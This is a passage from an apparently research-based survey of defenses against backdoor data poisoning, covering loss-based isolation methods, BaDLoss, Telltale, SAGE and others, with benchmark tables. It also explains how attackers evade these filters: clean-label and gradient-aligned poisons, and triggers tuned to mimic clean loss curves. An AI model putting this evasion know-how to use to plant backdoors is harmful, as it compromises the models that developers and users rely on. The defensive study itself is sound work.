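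During the first 90 epochs, the method moves the examples with the lowest loss into the clean pool. The model has trained only on the labels in that pool, so it hasn't learned the trigger. A cat labeled "dog" therefore still has a high loss, unlike in Anti-Backdoor Learning, where low loss marks the poisons. Unusual clean pictures also have a high loss, which makes them hard to tell from poisons.

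To separate these pictures from the poisons, Gao and colleagues train a temporary copy of the model for one epoch on the whole dataset with all its labels. The poisons' loss drops to almost zero, while the loss on difficult clean pictures falls much less. The method then adds the examples whose loss fell least to the clean pool. Because it measures how fast the loss falls as well as how high it is, it avoids the main drawback of a high-loss filter, which is that it discards rare clean examples.

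*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) introduces PIPD, which is designed to flag fewer clean examples than such methods do. PIPD uses loss only to choose its initial groups. It trains with the modified loss from Anti-Backdoor Learning, then takes the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as probable poisons and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean. Next, it finds the network's channels, or internal feature detectors, that respond much more strongly to the probable poisons than to the probably clean examples. It scores every example by its total response on those channels and divides the dataset into two clusters. It adds the examples in the clean cluster to the probably clean group and repeats the process.

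Chen and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, with a 5% poisoning rate for most attacks. In the table below, the first two columns are averages over seven attacks and the last two are averages over nine.

| Method | Poisons flagged | Clean examples flagged | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | – | 98.91% | 94.04% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 90.64% | 1.07% | 2.70% | 89.41% |
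| Adaptive splitting | 94.74% | 47.70% | 1.66% | 93.01% |
| PIPD | 99.95% | 0.06% | 0.43% | 94.50% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning must have isolated more than 1% of the data in this comparison to flag this many poisons. Adaptive splitting flags nearly half the clean examples because it treats half the dataset as polluted. The model still loses little accuracy, since it learns from those pictures without their labels.

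In a test with 20% poisons, one round of PIPD left a simple patch attack with a success rate of 99.81%, and a second round cut it to 0.54%. When Chen and colleagues deliberately filled 80% of the initial group of probable poisons with clean pictures, PIPD still found more than 99% of the poisons in each of five attacks. However, the method assumes that the defender already knows the dataset contains poisons.

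Text classifiers raise a different problem, because some of their triggers are spread thinly over a whole sentence. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, start from the "easy-to-learn" corner of the dataset map described by Swayamdipta and colleagues. They replace mean confidence with a score that emphasizes extreme confidence. If *p*ₑ is the probability of the listed label after epoch *e*, the score is the average over epochs of

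1 / (1 − *p*ₑ)

This is 10 for a probability of 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. An ordinary average would barely distinguish the last two.

The 1% of examples with the highest scores become seeds. SEEP then represents each text as a list of numbers from the model's last hidden layer and adds the five nearest neighbors of every seed. It repeats this with the new members and stops when the neighbors it finds are too far from the original seeds. This step, called label propagation, can find poisons that the model learned late if their representations are close to those of the poisons it learned early.

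He et al. tested SEEP on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with 20% of the training data poisoned. Against a trigger made of synonym substitutions, removing examples by the confidence score alone left the attack success rate at 95.6%. SEEP removed the same number of examples and lowered the rate to 29.4%. That is close to the best possible result, because a model trained without poisons gave the attacker's label to 22.4% of the altered test sentences by mistake. Against a fixed sentence inserted into the text, the score alone worked almost as well as SEEP. The extra step therefore matters most when the trigger is hard to learn. On a dataset of offensive posts, however, the synonym attack still succeeded 76.9% of the time after SEEP, compared with 49.6% for a model trained without poisons.

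Graph data makes loss even harder to use. A graph consists of nodes, such as user accounts, joined by links, and a graph neural network classifies each node partly from its neighbors' features. *XGBD* describes isolating the lowest-loss samples as an emerging strategy for images and text, but *MADE* (2024) reports that the standard isolation step performs poorly on graphs. Jin and colleagues trace the difficulty to the links. When a poisoned node's loss falls early, the losses of nearby clean nodes in the same class start to fall too, until the two groups' losses overlap. Their method, LoSplit, looks for the early epoch at which the losses are furthest apart and splits the nodes there. It then gives the suspected nodes random labels and applies gradient ascent to weaken the backdoor. Jin and colleagues report that this greatly lowers attack success rates on several datasets and keeps accuracy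 on clean nodes high.

### Training a model to know only the backdoor

The methods above mostly rely on a gap between poisons and clean examples appearing on its own. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that defenders should create the gap themselves, since they, not the attacker, control training. Their method, confusion training, makes the model forget the real task while leaving the backdoor in place.

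It begins with a model trained normally on the poisoned dataset. The defender also needs a small set of clean pictures, 2,000 in the main experiments on CIFAR-10. At every further training step, the model sees a batch from the poisoned dataset together with a batch of these clean pictures carrying random wrong labels. The combined loss is

[loss on the dataset batch + (λ − 1) × loss on the mislabeled batch] / λ

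where λ is large enough that the mislabeled batch dominates. The wrong labels change at each step, so the model can't memorize them. It loses the connection between whiskers and "cat". But none of the mislabeled pictures contains the trigger, so nothing in that batch disturbs the link between the red square and "dog". At the end, the method flags every example whose listed label the model still predicts.

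Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. In every case, it found at least 94% of the poisons and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean pictures. After removal and retraining, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. However, with only 250 trusted pictures, the method flagged up to 21.4% of the clean pictures. It also often failed with two of the four network designs tested, apparently because those networks are harder to train.

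HARVEY, the method that Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, propose, does without trusted data. They reason that a strongly backdoored model is easier to obtain than a clean one, so a defender should train one deliberately and use it to identify the poisons. Their method has four stages:

1. Train a model normally for 20 epochs and treat the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as suspect.
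2. Train a new model on the suspects and make it unlearn the rest. Use it to split the dataset again, keep the most suspicious examples, and repeat for several rounds.
3. Return clean examples that the final model has flagged by mistake, using the model from the first round to recognize them.
4. Train the final classifier on everything that is left.

The third stage is necessary because the model comes to associate the attacker's class with the backdoor and flags most clean examples of that class. Without this stage, if the attacker's label were "dog", the defender would lose most of the clean dog examples.

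HARVEY also replaces the usual loss, which has no upper limit and so no obvious cutoff, with one proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the listed label. This loss has a maximum, and HARVEY sets the cutoff at half of it, so it flags an example if *p* is above 0.5. The rule works because repeated unlearning has left the model confident about little except the poisons. It would work poorly on a normally trained model, which becomes confident about most of its training data.

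Zhao and Wressnegger tried six attacks on each of three combinations of network and dataset. The highest attack success rate after HARVEY was 1.83%, and average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an undefended model's. Anti-Backdoor Learning did well in most of these tests but failed in one, where an attack that blended a faint image into the pictures of a larger dataset still succeeded 99.99% of the time. HARVEY took 57 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 31 for ordinary training. About a third of the pictures it removed from CIFAR-10 were clean.

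### Easy clean examples, slow triggers and guessed cutoffs

Filters for easy examples also flag clean ones. About a third of CIFAR-10 is so easy that the networks trained by Toneva and colleagues never forgot it, and Zhao and Wressnegger found that some clean examples have losses as low as those of the poisons once training ends. Discarding easy examples by mistake should harm the model less than discarding rare ones, because a dataset usually contains many pictures similar to the easy ones. Gradient ascent on easy examples is riskier, since it trains the model to misclassify ordinary pictures. When Li and colleagues applied their method to a clean copy of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 89.12% to 88.41%. But when Qi and colleagues ran it on clean traffic signs, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 84.0%.

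How quickly the loss falls on average also only imperfectly predicts which attacks these defenses will stop. Li and colleagues' defense reduced the success rates of three attacks to below 0.1%, even though those attacks' poisons took longer than two epochs to reach a loss near zero. It did worse against two attacks whose poisons the network learned almost at once, leaving success rates of 16% and 18%. One of these blends a pattern into the whole picture, and Li and colleagues suspect that such patterns are hard to isolate because clean pictures can contain similar ones.

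Fine-tuning can change the order of learning. In the James Bond experiment of Wan and colleagues, the model handled most of the clean data after two epochs, but the poisons still had a high loss. A plausible reason is that a language model learns during pretraining much of what it needs to judge sentiment, whereas an image classifier trained from scratch has no such advantage. The share of poisons probably matters too. It was about 2% in that experiment and 20% in most of the SEEP tests, where the poisons tended to have high confidence. Other measurements confirm that models learn some backdoors faster than clean data and others more slowly, so a defender can't assume either order.

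The defender must also decide how many examples to isolate without knowing how many poisons there are. Li and colleagues report that isolation rates below 5% generally worked, while higher rates reduced accuracy. Gao and colleagues found Anti-Backdoor Learning sensitive to its settings and searched for the best settings before comparing it with their own method. A real defender can't run that search, because it requires knowing how often the attack succeeds.

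This problem gets worse when poisons are rare. If 250 of a million examples are poisons and a defense isolates 1% of the examples, at most 2.5% of the isolated set would be poisons, and gradient ascent on it would mostly damage what the model has learned from clean data. Most experiments with these methods used between 5% and 20% poisons, whereas the attacks by Souly and colleagues succeeded with a fraction of a percent. The experiments also usually involved one attack at a time, which Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) criticize as unrealistic in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*.

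Attackers can also exploit the assumption that poisons are easy to learn. In 2021, Li and colleagues acknowledged that an attack might keep the poisons' loss high, but said nobody knew how without controlling the training. Qi and colleagues then tested Anti-Backdoor Learning on three attacks that make poisons harder to fit by complicating the relation between trigger and label. On CIFAR-10, all three attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time after the defense. Confusion training reduced each attack's success rate to below 3%.

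The low number of poisons may explain part of this failure. Qi and colleagues used close to the minimum each attack needed. Chen and colleagues tested one of the same three attacks with 5% poisons, and Anti-Backdoor Learning cut its success rate to 4.77%. But even with the few poisons Qi and colleagues used, that attack succeeded every time against an undefended network. This weakens the argument that a backdoor must be easy to learn to work well. Discarding both the easiest and the hardest examples would not be enough either, since the attacker could aim for poisons that the model learns at about the same rate as everything else.

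## Comparing each example's loss curve with those of trusted examples

Alex and colleagues, who criticized testing one attack at a time, found that models learned some poisons quickly and others slowly in the same set of experiments. A filter that removes only hard or only easy examples would therefore miss some of them. The researchers proposed BaDLoss, which compares every example's loss curve with the curves of a few hundred examples the defender trusts. It removes the examples whose curves differ most, in either direction.

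### Backdoors on both sides of the clean curve

Alex and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with each of seven backdoor attacks in turn. Two attacks put a small mark in a corner of the picture, either a four-pixel checkerboard or a single pixel. Three blend a faint pattern of random noise, dimples or stripes into the whole picture. Another changes the picture's frequency content. The seventh, Narcissus, uses a trigger that the attacker computes in advance, and it needs to poison only 25 of the 50,000 training pictures. For all seven attacks, the poisons' average loss curve over 50 epochs differed from that of the clean pictures, but it fell faster for some attacks and more slowly for others.

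Random blending made the poisoned pictures much harder to learn than clean ones when few pictures carried the noise, but easier when enough did. This is probably because the pattern is faint in any one picture, so the network learns a strong link between noise and label only when many poisons reinforce it. The attacker chooses how many poisons to add and the defender doesn't know the number, so even a defender who guesses the type of attack can't tell which way the poisons' loss curves will deviate.

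Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, also found that poisons' loss can be lower or higher than that of clean pictures. When the trigger was a white square and the backdoor worked on pictures from every class, the poisons' loss stayed lower. They also tested a partial backdoor, which works only on pictures from one class, such as airplanes. The attacker adds "cover" pictures from other classes that show the square but keep their correct labels, so the square alone no longer predicts the label. The poisons' loss was then often higher than that of clean pictures. Poisons from the Narcissus attack always had a higher loss than clean pictures.

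A filter that removes examples from only one end of the loss range can do worse than random selection when the poisons are at the other end. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tried to pick clean pictures out of a poisoned CIFAR-10 by keeping those with the highest loss after five epochs, assuming that poisons have low loss. In one attack, which only changed labels, a sixth of the attacked class was poisoned, so a random selection would have been 83.3% clean. The filter's selection was 69.0% clean. If a dataset contains both quickly and slowly learned poisons, no single loss cutoff removes both.

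### How BaDLoss works

BaDLoss builds on an earlier method that used loss curves to find mislabeled examples. With the settings that Alex and colleagues chose, it works as follows:

1. Include 250 trusted clean examples in the training set.
2. Train a model on everything for 30 epochs and record the loss on each example after every epoch. Skip any epoch in which the average loss jumps to more than twice its recent level.
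3. For each untrusted example, find the 50 trusted examples with the most similar loss curves, and compute its average distance from them.
4. Discard the 40% of examples with the largest average distance.
5. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.

The distance treats each curve as a list of numbers. If an example has losses *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*₃₀ and a trusted example has losses *g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*₃₀, the distance between them is

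√[(*s*₁ − *g*₁)² + (*s*₂ − *g*₂)² + … + (*s*₃₀ − *g*₃₀)²]

Squaring the differences removes their sign, so a loss that is 0.3 too low counts as much as one that is 0.3 too high. The three photographs from the invented cat-and-dog example illustrate this when compared with a single trusted picture.

| Photograph | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Distance from trusted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
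| Trusted cat | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Cat with a red square, label "dog" (poison) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Cat in poor light, label "cat" | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Hairless cat, label "cat" | 1.90 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 1.53 |

The poison gets a slightly higher score than the cat in poor light, but the hairless cat scores more than twice as high as either. A loss curve can be further above the trusted curve than below it, because a loss can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. Even a poison with zero loss in every epoch would be only 0.78 away from this trusted curve. The defender may therefore have to discard many slow clean examples before reaching the fast poisons.

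Using the 50 nearest curves, a fifth of the trusted set, adds to this difficulty because the method then compares a quickly learned poison mainly with the easiest fifth of the trusted pictures. If the model learns those pictures almost as quickly as the poison, the poison looks normal.

### Results with one attack and with several

Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. They left Narcissus out of the GTSRB tests because its trigger is hard to compute for images of varying size. They ran each attack alone, then all of them together, each aimed at a different class. Together the poisons made up about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB. The team tuned the defenses on CIFAR-10 and applied them unchanged to GTSRB, as a defender who couldn't measure the attack success rate would have to do.

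Alex and colleagues compared BaDLoss with six older defenses, including an altered version of Anti-Backdoor Learning. They found the original's gradient ascent unstable, so they instead deleted the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and retrained.

| Test | Measure | No defense | Anti-Backdoor Learning (altered) | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single attacks | Attack success rate | 79.20% | 81.34% | 4.02% |
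| | Clean accuracy | 91.89% | 91.14% | 85.05% |
| CIFAR-10, all attacks at once | Attack success rate | 81.12% | 63.87% | 7.98% |
| | Clean accuracy | 91.76% | 90.73% | 88.43% |
| GTSRB, single attacks | Attack success rate | 74.41% | 45.45% | 32.70% |
| | Clean accuracy | 97.63% | 96.28% | 94.65% |
| GTSRB, all attacks at once | Attack success rate | 89.24% | 86.20% | 10.29% |
| | Clean accuracy | 97.09% | 97.13% | 94.75% |

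The figures for Anti-Backdoor Learning are weak evidence about the original method, since gradient ascent can break a backdoor that deletion leaves intact. But they do show whether the poisons had the lowest losses. Most of the single attacks on CIFAR-10 altered 1% of the pictures, so deleting the 15% with the lowest losses should have removed every poison if this were true. The checkerboard attack still succeeded 92.36% of the time, so enough of its poisons to keep the backdoor working had higher losses when the defender measured them.

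BaDLoss keeps attack success rates low but discards many clean examples. When 500 of 50,000 pictures are poisons, discarding 40% removes about 20,000 pictures, of which at least 19,500 are clean. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by almost seven percentage points in the single-attack tests. Alex and colleagues chose 40% for datasets with several attacks and acknowledge that it is too high for one attack. A defender who doesn't know how many attacks a dataset contains can't adjust the percentage to match.

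Some failures are also not visible in the averages. The attacker adds the stripes only to pictures that keep their correct labels. When this was the only attack, BaDLoss did not reduce its success rate, which went from 18.90% to 19.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.95% to 60.70% on GTSRB. Random blending on GTSRB still succeeded 67.26% of the time.

Neural Cleanse, an older defense, did much better than BaDLoss on single attacks against GTSRB, with an average attack success rate of 9.72%. It computes the smallest change that would make the model assign every picture to a given class, and flags the class if that change is unusually small compared with those for other classes. It gave no protection when the attackers targeted several classes at once, probably because no single class stood out.

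One attack can also make another more effective. The single-pixel attack on GTSRB succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside the others. Alex and colleagues suspect that the checkerboard, which appears in the same corner, made the network more sensitive to that corner. Results for a single attack therefore do not reliably predict how well it will work in a dataset that several people have poisoned.

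In the published version of the study, Alex and colleagues added tests on larger images. With several attacks at once, their average success rate under BaDLoss was 19.17% on Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photo collection. On ImageNet-1k, which has a thousand classes, BaDLoss lowered the rate from 88.57% to 15.61%.

### Frequencies in the loss curve

Gao, Peng and colleagues doubted that raw loss curves could separate poisons from clean examples reliably. They plotted the curves from a simple white-square attack so that similar curves appeared close together, and the poisons were scattered among the clean pictures. Their method, Telltale, transforms the curves first and needs no trusted examples:

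1. Train a model normally until its loss on validation data levels off, then continue for a set number of epochs.
2. Keep only the losses recorded after that point.
3. Compress each curve into a shorter list of numbers with a small neural network.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites the list as a sum of regular waves and gives the height and starting point of each wave.
5. Group the results with a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance, and remove the examples that stand apart.

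The reason for the fourth step is easiest to see with uncompressed losses. An example with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 has the same average as one with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The Fourier transform assigns all the variation in the first to a fast wave and all the variation in the second to a slower one. The transform is reversible, so it adds no information, but describing the waves by height and starting point changes which examples lie close together.

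The second step makes Telltale very different from BaDLoss, which uses the first 30 epochs. After training has converged, almost every loss is low, and Telltale relies on the small fluctuations that remain. Gao, Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the model learning the backdoor as a separate task, though this doesn't predict what the fluctuations should look like.

They tested Telltale on several kinds of attack. The false positive rates are the shares of clean examples it removed.

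| Attack | Poisons in the data | Poisons found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Faint image blended in, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| Slight warping, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| Invisible noise specific to each picture, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% |
| Partial backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
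| Adaptive blending, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| Coughing sound, spoken commands | 3% | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Noise, spoken digits | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Misspelled word, film reviews | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| Added word, short questions | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| White square, estimating age from faces | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

The paper's abstract gives 95.52% as the lowest detection rate and 0.61% as the highest false positive rate. The results on the spoken digits and adaptive blending fall outside those bounds, as does the result on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, where Telltale flagged 1.24% of the pictures. Telltale's results are still good. Confusion training, the method that makes a model forget the real task, found only 12% of the Narcissus poisons in the same experiments.

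Narcissus needs so few poisons that precision was low even at a false positive rate of 0.61%. Telltale found 24 of the 25 poisons but also removed about 305 clean pictures, so only about 7% of the pictures it flagged were poisons. The poisons it missed in other attacks were often harmless. For example, it missed 67 warped pictures, but the backdoored model didn't assign 40 of them to the attacker's class.

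The results are harder to rely on because Gao, Peng and colleagues measured how many poisons Telltale finds but did not retrain on the cleaned data to see whether the attacks still worked. How well Telltale separates poisons from clean pictures also depends on every processing step. Without the Fourier transform, it found 83.30% of the poisons in a simple attack but also flagged 40.10% of the clean pictures. Using the whole loss curve instead of its last part lowered detection of Narcissus from 96% to 84%.

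### Poisons whose curves match

BaDLoss can't remove a poison whose loss curve looks like that of a clean example, as Alex and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that an attacker could produce such curves by choosing the trigger and the number of poisons, or by computing the trigger with an added penalty for any difference from clean losses. The first approach might work with random blending. Its poisons are learned more slowly than clean pictures when there are few of them and faster when there are many, so their average speed presumably matches that of clean pictures at some number in between.

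Nobody appears to have published a test of BaDLoss against poisons built this way. The nearest experiments involve other defenses. Gao and colleagues, who developed adaptive splitting, first trained a clean model, then used it to compute triggers that would shrink the gap between the drops in loss on poisons and on clean pictures. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defense and 1.4% of the time against adaptive splitting. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes an attack whose triggers are meant to make the poisons slower to learn. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time against ordinary training and never against the paper's proposed defense.

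These results are encouraging for the two defenses but leave the question about BaDLoss open, because both attacks targeted the speed of learning and neither tried to match a whole loss curve. A defense may stop such an attack because the attacker failed to hide the poisons, in which case a better attacker might succeed. The adaptive blending attack in the Telltale tests doesn't answer the question either, since it hides poisons among the model's internal features instead of in the loss.

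Matching clean curves may require a fainter trigger. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), many poisons escaped a filter based on the uncertainty of the model's predictions, but most of the ones that escaped were pictures with a faint trigger. An attacker also has to predict the curves of a model that someone else will train. However, the match doesn't have to be close. BaDLoss keeps 60% of the data, so a poison only has to look more normal than the strangest 40%. The stripes and random blending on GTSRB got past it without any attempt to imitate clean curves.

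### When the curves converge without an attacker's help

In contrastive learning, the loss curves become similar because of how the model trains. The training program makes two altered versions of each unlabeled picture, for example by cropping and recoloring it, and rewards the model for representing the two versions similarly and other pictures differently. A developer can later train a classifier on these representations with a small amount of labeled data.

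Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, compared how fast the loss on poisons and clean pictures fell under supervised and contrastive learning, with 1% poisons in each case. Under supervised learning, the poisons' loss fell much faster. Under three contrastive learning methods, on three datasets, the two losses fell at about the same pace. The attacks on contrastive learning could still be strong, with a success rate of 98.3% in one test on CIFAR-10.

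Their explanation is that without labels, the model can associate the trigger with the attacker's class only through the picture's ordinary content. In supervised training, the label provides that association, so the model can fit a poison from the trigger alone. Without labels, the model must learn the cat as well as the red square, and learning the cat takes as long as it does for clean pictures. When Li, Pang and colleagues made the trigger stronger, the attack success rate rose to 100% and then fell, as the trigger crowded out the content that the attack relied on.

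They also measured how many poisons Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates.

| Share of data isolated | Poisons found, supervised | Poisons found, contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% |

At 1%, the contrastive result is little better than chance. At 5%, the method found almost 40% of the poisons, whereas a random selection would find 5%. The losses therefore still help somewhat to identify the poisons, even though their averages fall together. Alex and colleagues expect BaDLoss to do far worse in contrastive learning than in supervised training, but they didn't test this.

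Rare clean examples have the opposite problem, because their curves look abnormal. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may flag more examples from small classes, because a model's losses on them are less stable. Comparing each example with its 50 nearest trusted curves probably makes this worse. GTSRB has 43 classes, so 250 trusted pictures are fewer than six per class on average. A rare sign may have two or three trusted pictures, so most of the 50 curves nearest to a new picture of it come from other signs. If those signs are easier to learn, the picture of the rare sign gets a high score.

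In a test on GTSRB in which the largest class had nine times as many pictures as the smallest, Telltale found 99.15% of the poisons in a partial backdoor and flagged only 0.18% of the clean pictures. The share of clean pictures flagged could still be much higher in a small class. In two of the attacks on CIFAR-10, the model misclassified about 59% of the clean pictures that Telltale flagged, so Telltale's false positives tend to be pictures that are hard to classify.

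### How far to trust the trusted examples

BaDLoss needs 250 examples that are known to be clean. Alex and colleagues assume that people could produce or check that many by hand. To test manual checking, Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional inspectors to find the poisons in 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, where each set had 100 poisons from a different attack. The inspectors caught 91.67% of the pictures with only a wrong label. When the attacker had altered the picture and left the label alone, they missed more than 86% of the poisons; marking a tenth of the pictures at random would have missed 90%. The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures.

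A defense that relies on a clean set can fail badly if the set contains even a few poisons. One detector found 99.95% of the poisons when its 100 reference pictures were all clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was a poison. An attack's success rate against another defense rose from 12.58% to 81.82% when there were 8 poisons among the 1,000 trusted pictures.

Zeng and colleagues didn't include BaDLoss among the five defenses they tested. It should be less fragile when some trusted examples are poisons, because it averages over all of them. If one of 50 trusted examples is a poison, similar poisons are close to its curve but still far from the other 49, so their scores fall by only about 2%. Ten poisons among the 50 would lower the scores by about a fifth, which could bring many poisons below the cutoff. A defender who drew 250 examples at random from a dataset with 8% poisons would get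 about 20 poisons before any checking, though these might come from several attacks with different curves.

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) argue that a much smaller set, checked much more carefully, is more realistic. They also keep the poisons found during checking. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 verified pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. SAGE compares pictures by similarity rather than by loss curves, using a network trained on a different dataset to measure how similar every training picture is to each of the 22. It then decides whether the picture is a poison by a vote among the verified pictures, with the most similar ones counting most.

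SAGE cut the success rates of the three attacks without a trigger from up to 100% to at most 5%. It found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and discarded less than 2% of the data. It was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, whose success rates fell from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. When Han, Atefi and colleagues picked SAGE's clean examples at random instead of taking two per class, it removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures instead of about 200. Class balance may also matter for BaDLoss, which has nothing suitable to compare a class with if its trusted set leaves that class out.

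SAGE still requires the defender to find two poisons first. If 1% of a dataset consists of clean-label poisons, a sample of 1,000 pictures contains about ten. Inspectors as accurate as those in the study by Zeng and colleagues would catch one or two of them and wrongly flag about 90 clean pictures. SAGE also assumes that the remaining poisons resemble the confirmed ones. An attacker could prevent this by making the poisons more varied, and it may not hold if several people poison the same dataset. Han, Atefi and colleagues didn't test what happens if there is a poison among the pictures verified as clean.

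Zeng and colleagues proposed selecting the trusted set automatically. Their method, META-SIFT, searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. The training part should be clean, because a model trained only on clean data should do badly on poisons. In their experiments, the selected trusted sets contained no poisons under a wide range of attacks. But the method again relies on the assumption that poisons are hard to fit, this time for a model that has never trained on them. If a clean model already fits a poison, nothing in META-SIFT's objective keeps that poison out of the trusted set.

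## Poisons built from behavior the model already has

A clean model can already fit a poison if the poison trains it to do something it would do anyway. A correctly labeled photograph or a sensible answer to an ordinary question may be such a poison. Filters based on loss have little basis for flagging these examples. However, an example the model already fits changes the model very little, which limits what the attacker can achieve. Researchers have found several ways around this limit, but they have seldom measured whether the resulting poisons have a low loss.

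### Why correct labels weaken a trigger

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, first showed how easily a defender can find dirty-label poisons. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures, then used it to measure the loss on each of the 50,000 pictures in a version of CIFAR-10 that included 100 poisons. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons, whereas 300 random pictures would usually include one or none.

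The attacker can avoid wrong labels by adding the trigger only to pictures from the attacker's own class. If that class is "dog", the attacker adds the red square to pictures of dogs and leaves their labels unchanged. But this simple clean-label attack barely works. About 75 dirty-label poisons were enough for a strong backdoor. When Turner and colleagues kept the labels correct, they added the trigger to 1,250 of the 5,000 pictures in a class, and the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

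The gradient explains the difference. A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. If the listed label has probability *p*, raising its score slightly lowers the loss at the rate

1 − *p*

The example's whole effect on the parameters shrinks along with this number. Suppose the model has learned from other dogs to give the label "dog" a probability of 0.99 for a dog with a red square. The rate is then 0.01. For a cat with a red square, mislabeled "dog", the model might start by giving that label a probability of 0.02, so the rate is 0.98. The model therefore learns far more about the square from the mislabeled cat than from the dog.

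Turner and colleagues responded by making the dogs harder to recognize before adding the trigger. One method used an image generator to blend in features of another class. Another made small changes that raised the loss of a separately trained classifier. People could still see the dogs. With the second method, 75 pictures were enough to raise the attack success rate above 50% for half the classes. The attack needed about 300 pictures when the trigger was fainter and the training program randomly cropped and flipped them.

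Turner and colleagues made the pictures harder to classify by adding random noise. A little noise strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it. They suggest that when a picture shows only noise and a red square, the model learns a weak link between the square and the label, because no visible animal features conflict with the square. The features of a real cat can then override that link. A good poison still shows some features of another animal, so the model has to learn to give the square more weight than those features.

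Turner and colleagues also found that the loss on these poisons was similar to the loss on clean pictures throughout training, and often much lower. Without the trigger, the same pictures kept a high loss, so the model had learned the square rather than the altered animals. A filter that discards high-loss examples during training would therefore keep most of these poisons, while a filter for very low loss might catch some.

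A classifier that has never seen the trigger would probably give the poisons a high loss, since the attacker altered them to confuse that kind of classifier. Turner and colleagues did not repeat their trusted-classifier test on the clean-label poisons, so we can't tell from their results how many it would find. Even if it flagged them all, a person checking the flagged pictures would see correctly labeled dogs.

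Newer attacks may not need this preparation. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that strong clean-label backdoors are possible without training a separate model or running a compute-intensive search for the trigger.

### Small changes that agree

An attacker can also combine many small effects instead of using a trigger. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) used slightly altered, correctly labeled pictures of Labradors to make a model classify a particular otter as a Labrador. EPIC, the filter for isolated gradients, is meant to stop attacks of this kind.

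The attack depends on the direction of the poisons' gradients. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on the otter with the label "Labrador", and let *G* be the sum of the poisons' gradients. Their alignment is

(*g* · *G*) / (|*g*| × |*G*|)

where *g* · *G* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*g*| and |*G*| are the lengths of the two gradients. The alignment is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. When it is positive, a small enough training step on the poisons also lowers the loss on the mislabeled otter.

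The formula ignores the size of the gradients, which varies greatly during training. When Geiping and colleagues tried to match size as well as direction, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%. Altering 0.05% of ImageNet was enough for the attack to succeed 80% of the time. Accuracy on other pictures hardly changed in the CIFAR-10 tests.

Geiping and colleagues then tested whether a filter could remove the poisons by looking for outliers among the model's internal features. They poisoned 2,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, or 40% of one class. Discarding 500 pictures, a tenth of that class, removed 248 poisons on average, compared with the 200 expected by chance. Discarding 1,000 removed 467, compared with 400 by chance. That still left more than 1,500 poisons, and 500 had been enough for a 90% success rate in another experiment.

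This is good evidence against that filter, but it isn't direct evidence about loss, which Geiping and colleagues did not report for the poisons. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that loss filters mostly removed clean pictures when used against attacks of this kind.

### How much an easy example can teach

The factor 1 − *p* limits the effect of any one easy example. If the gradients point in the same direction and differ only by this factor, it takes 50 examples with a probability of 0.99 to match one with a probability of 0.5. An attacker who wants each poison to look ordinary therefore needs more of them, or has to make their small effects push the model in the same direction.

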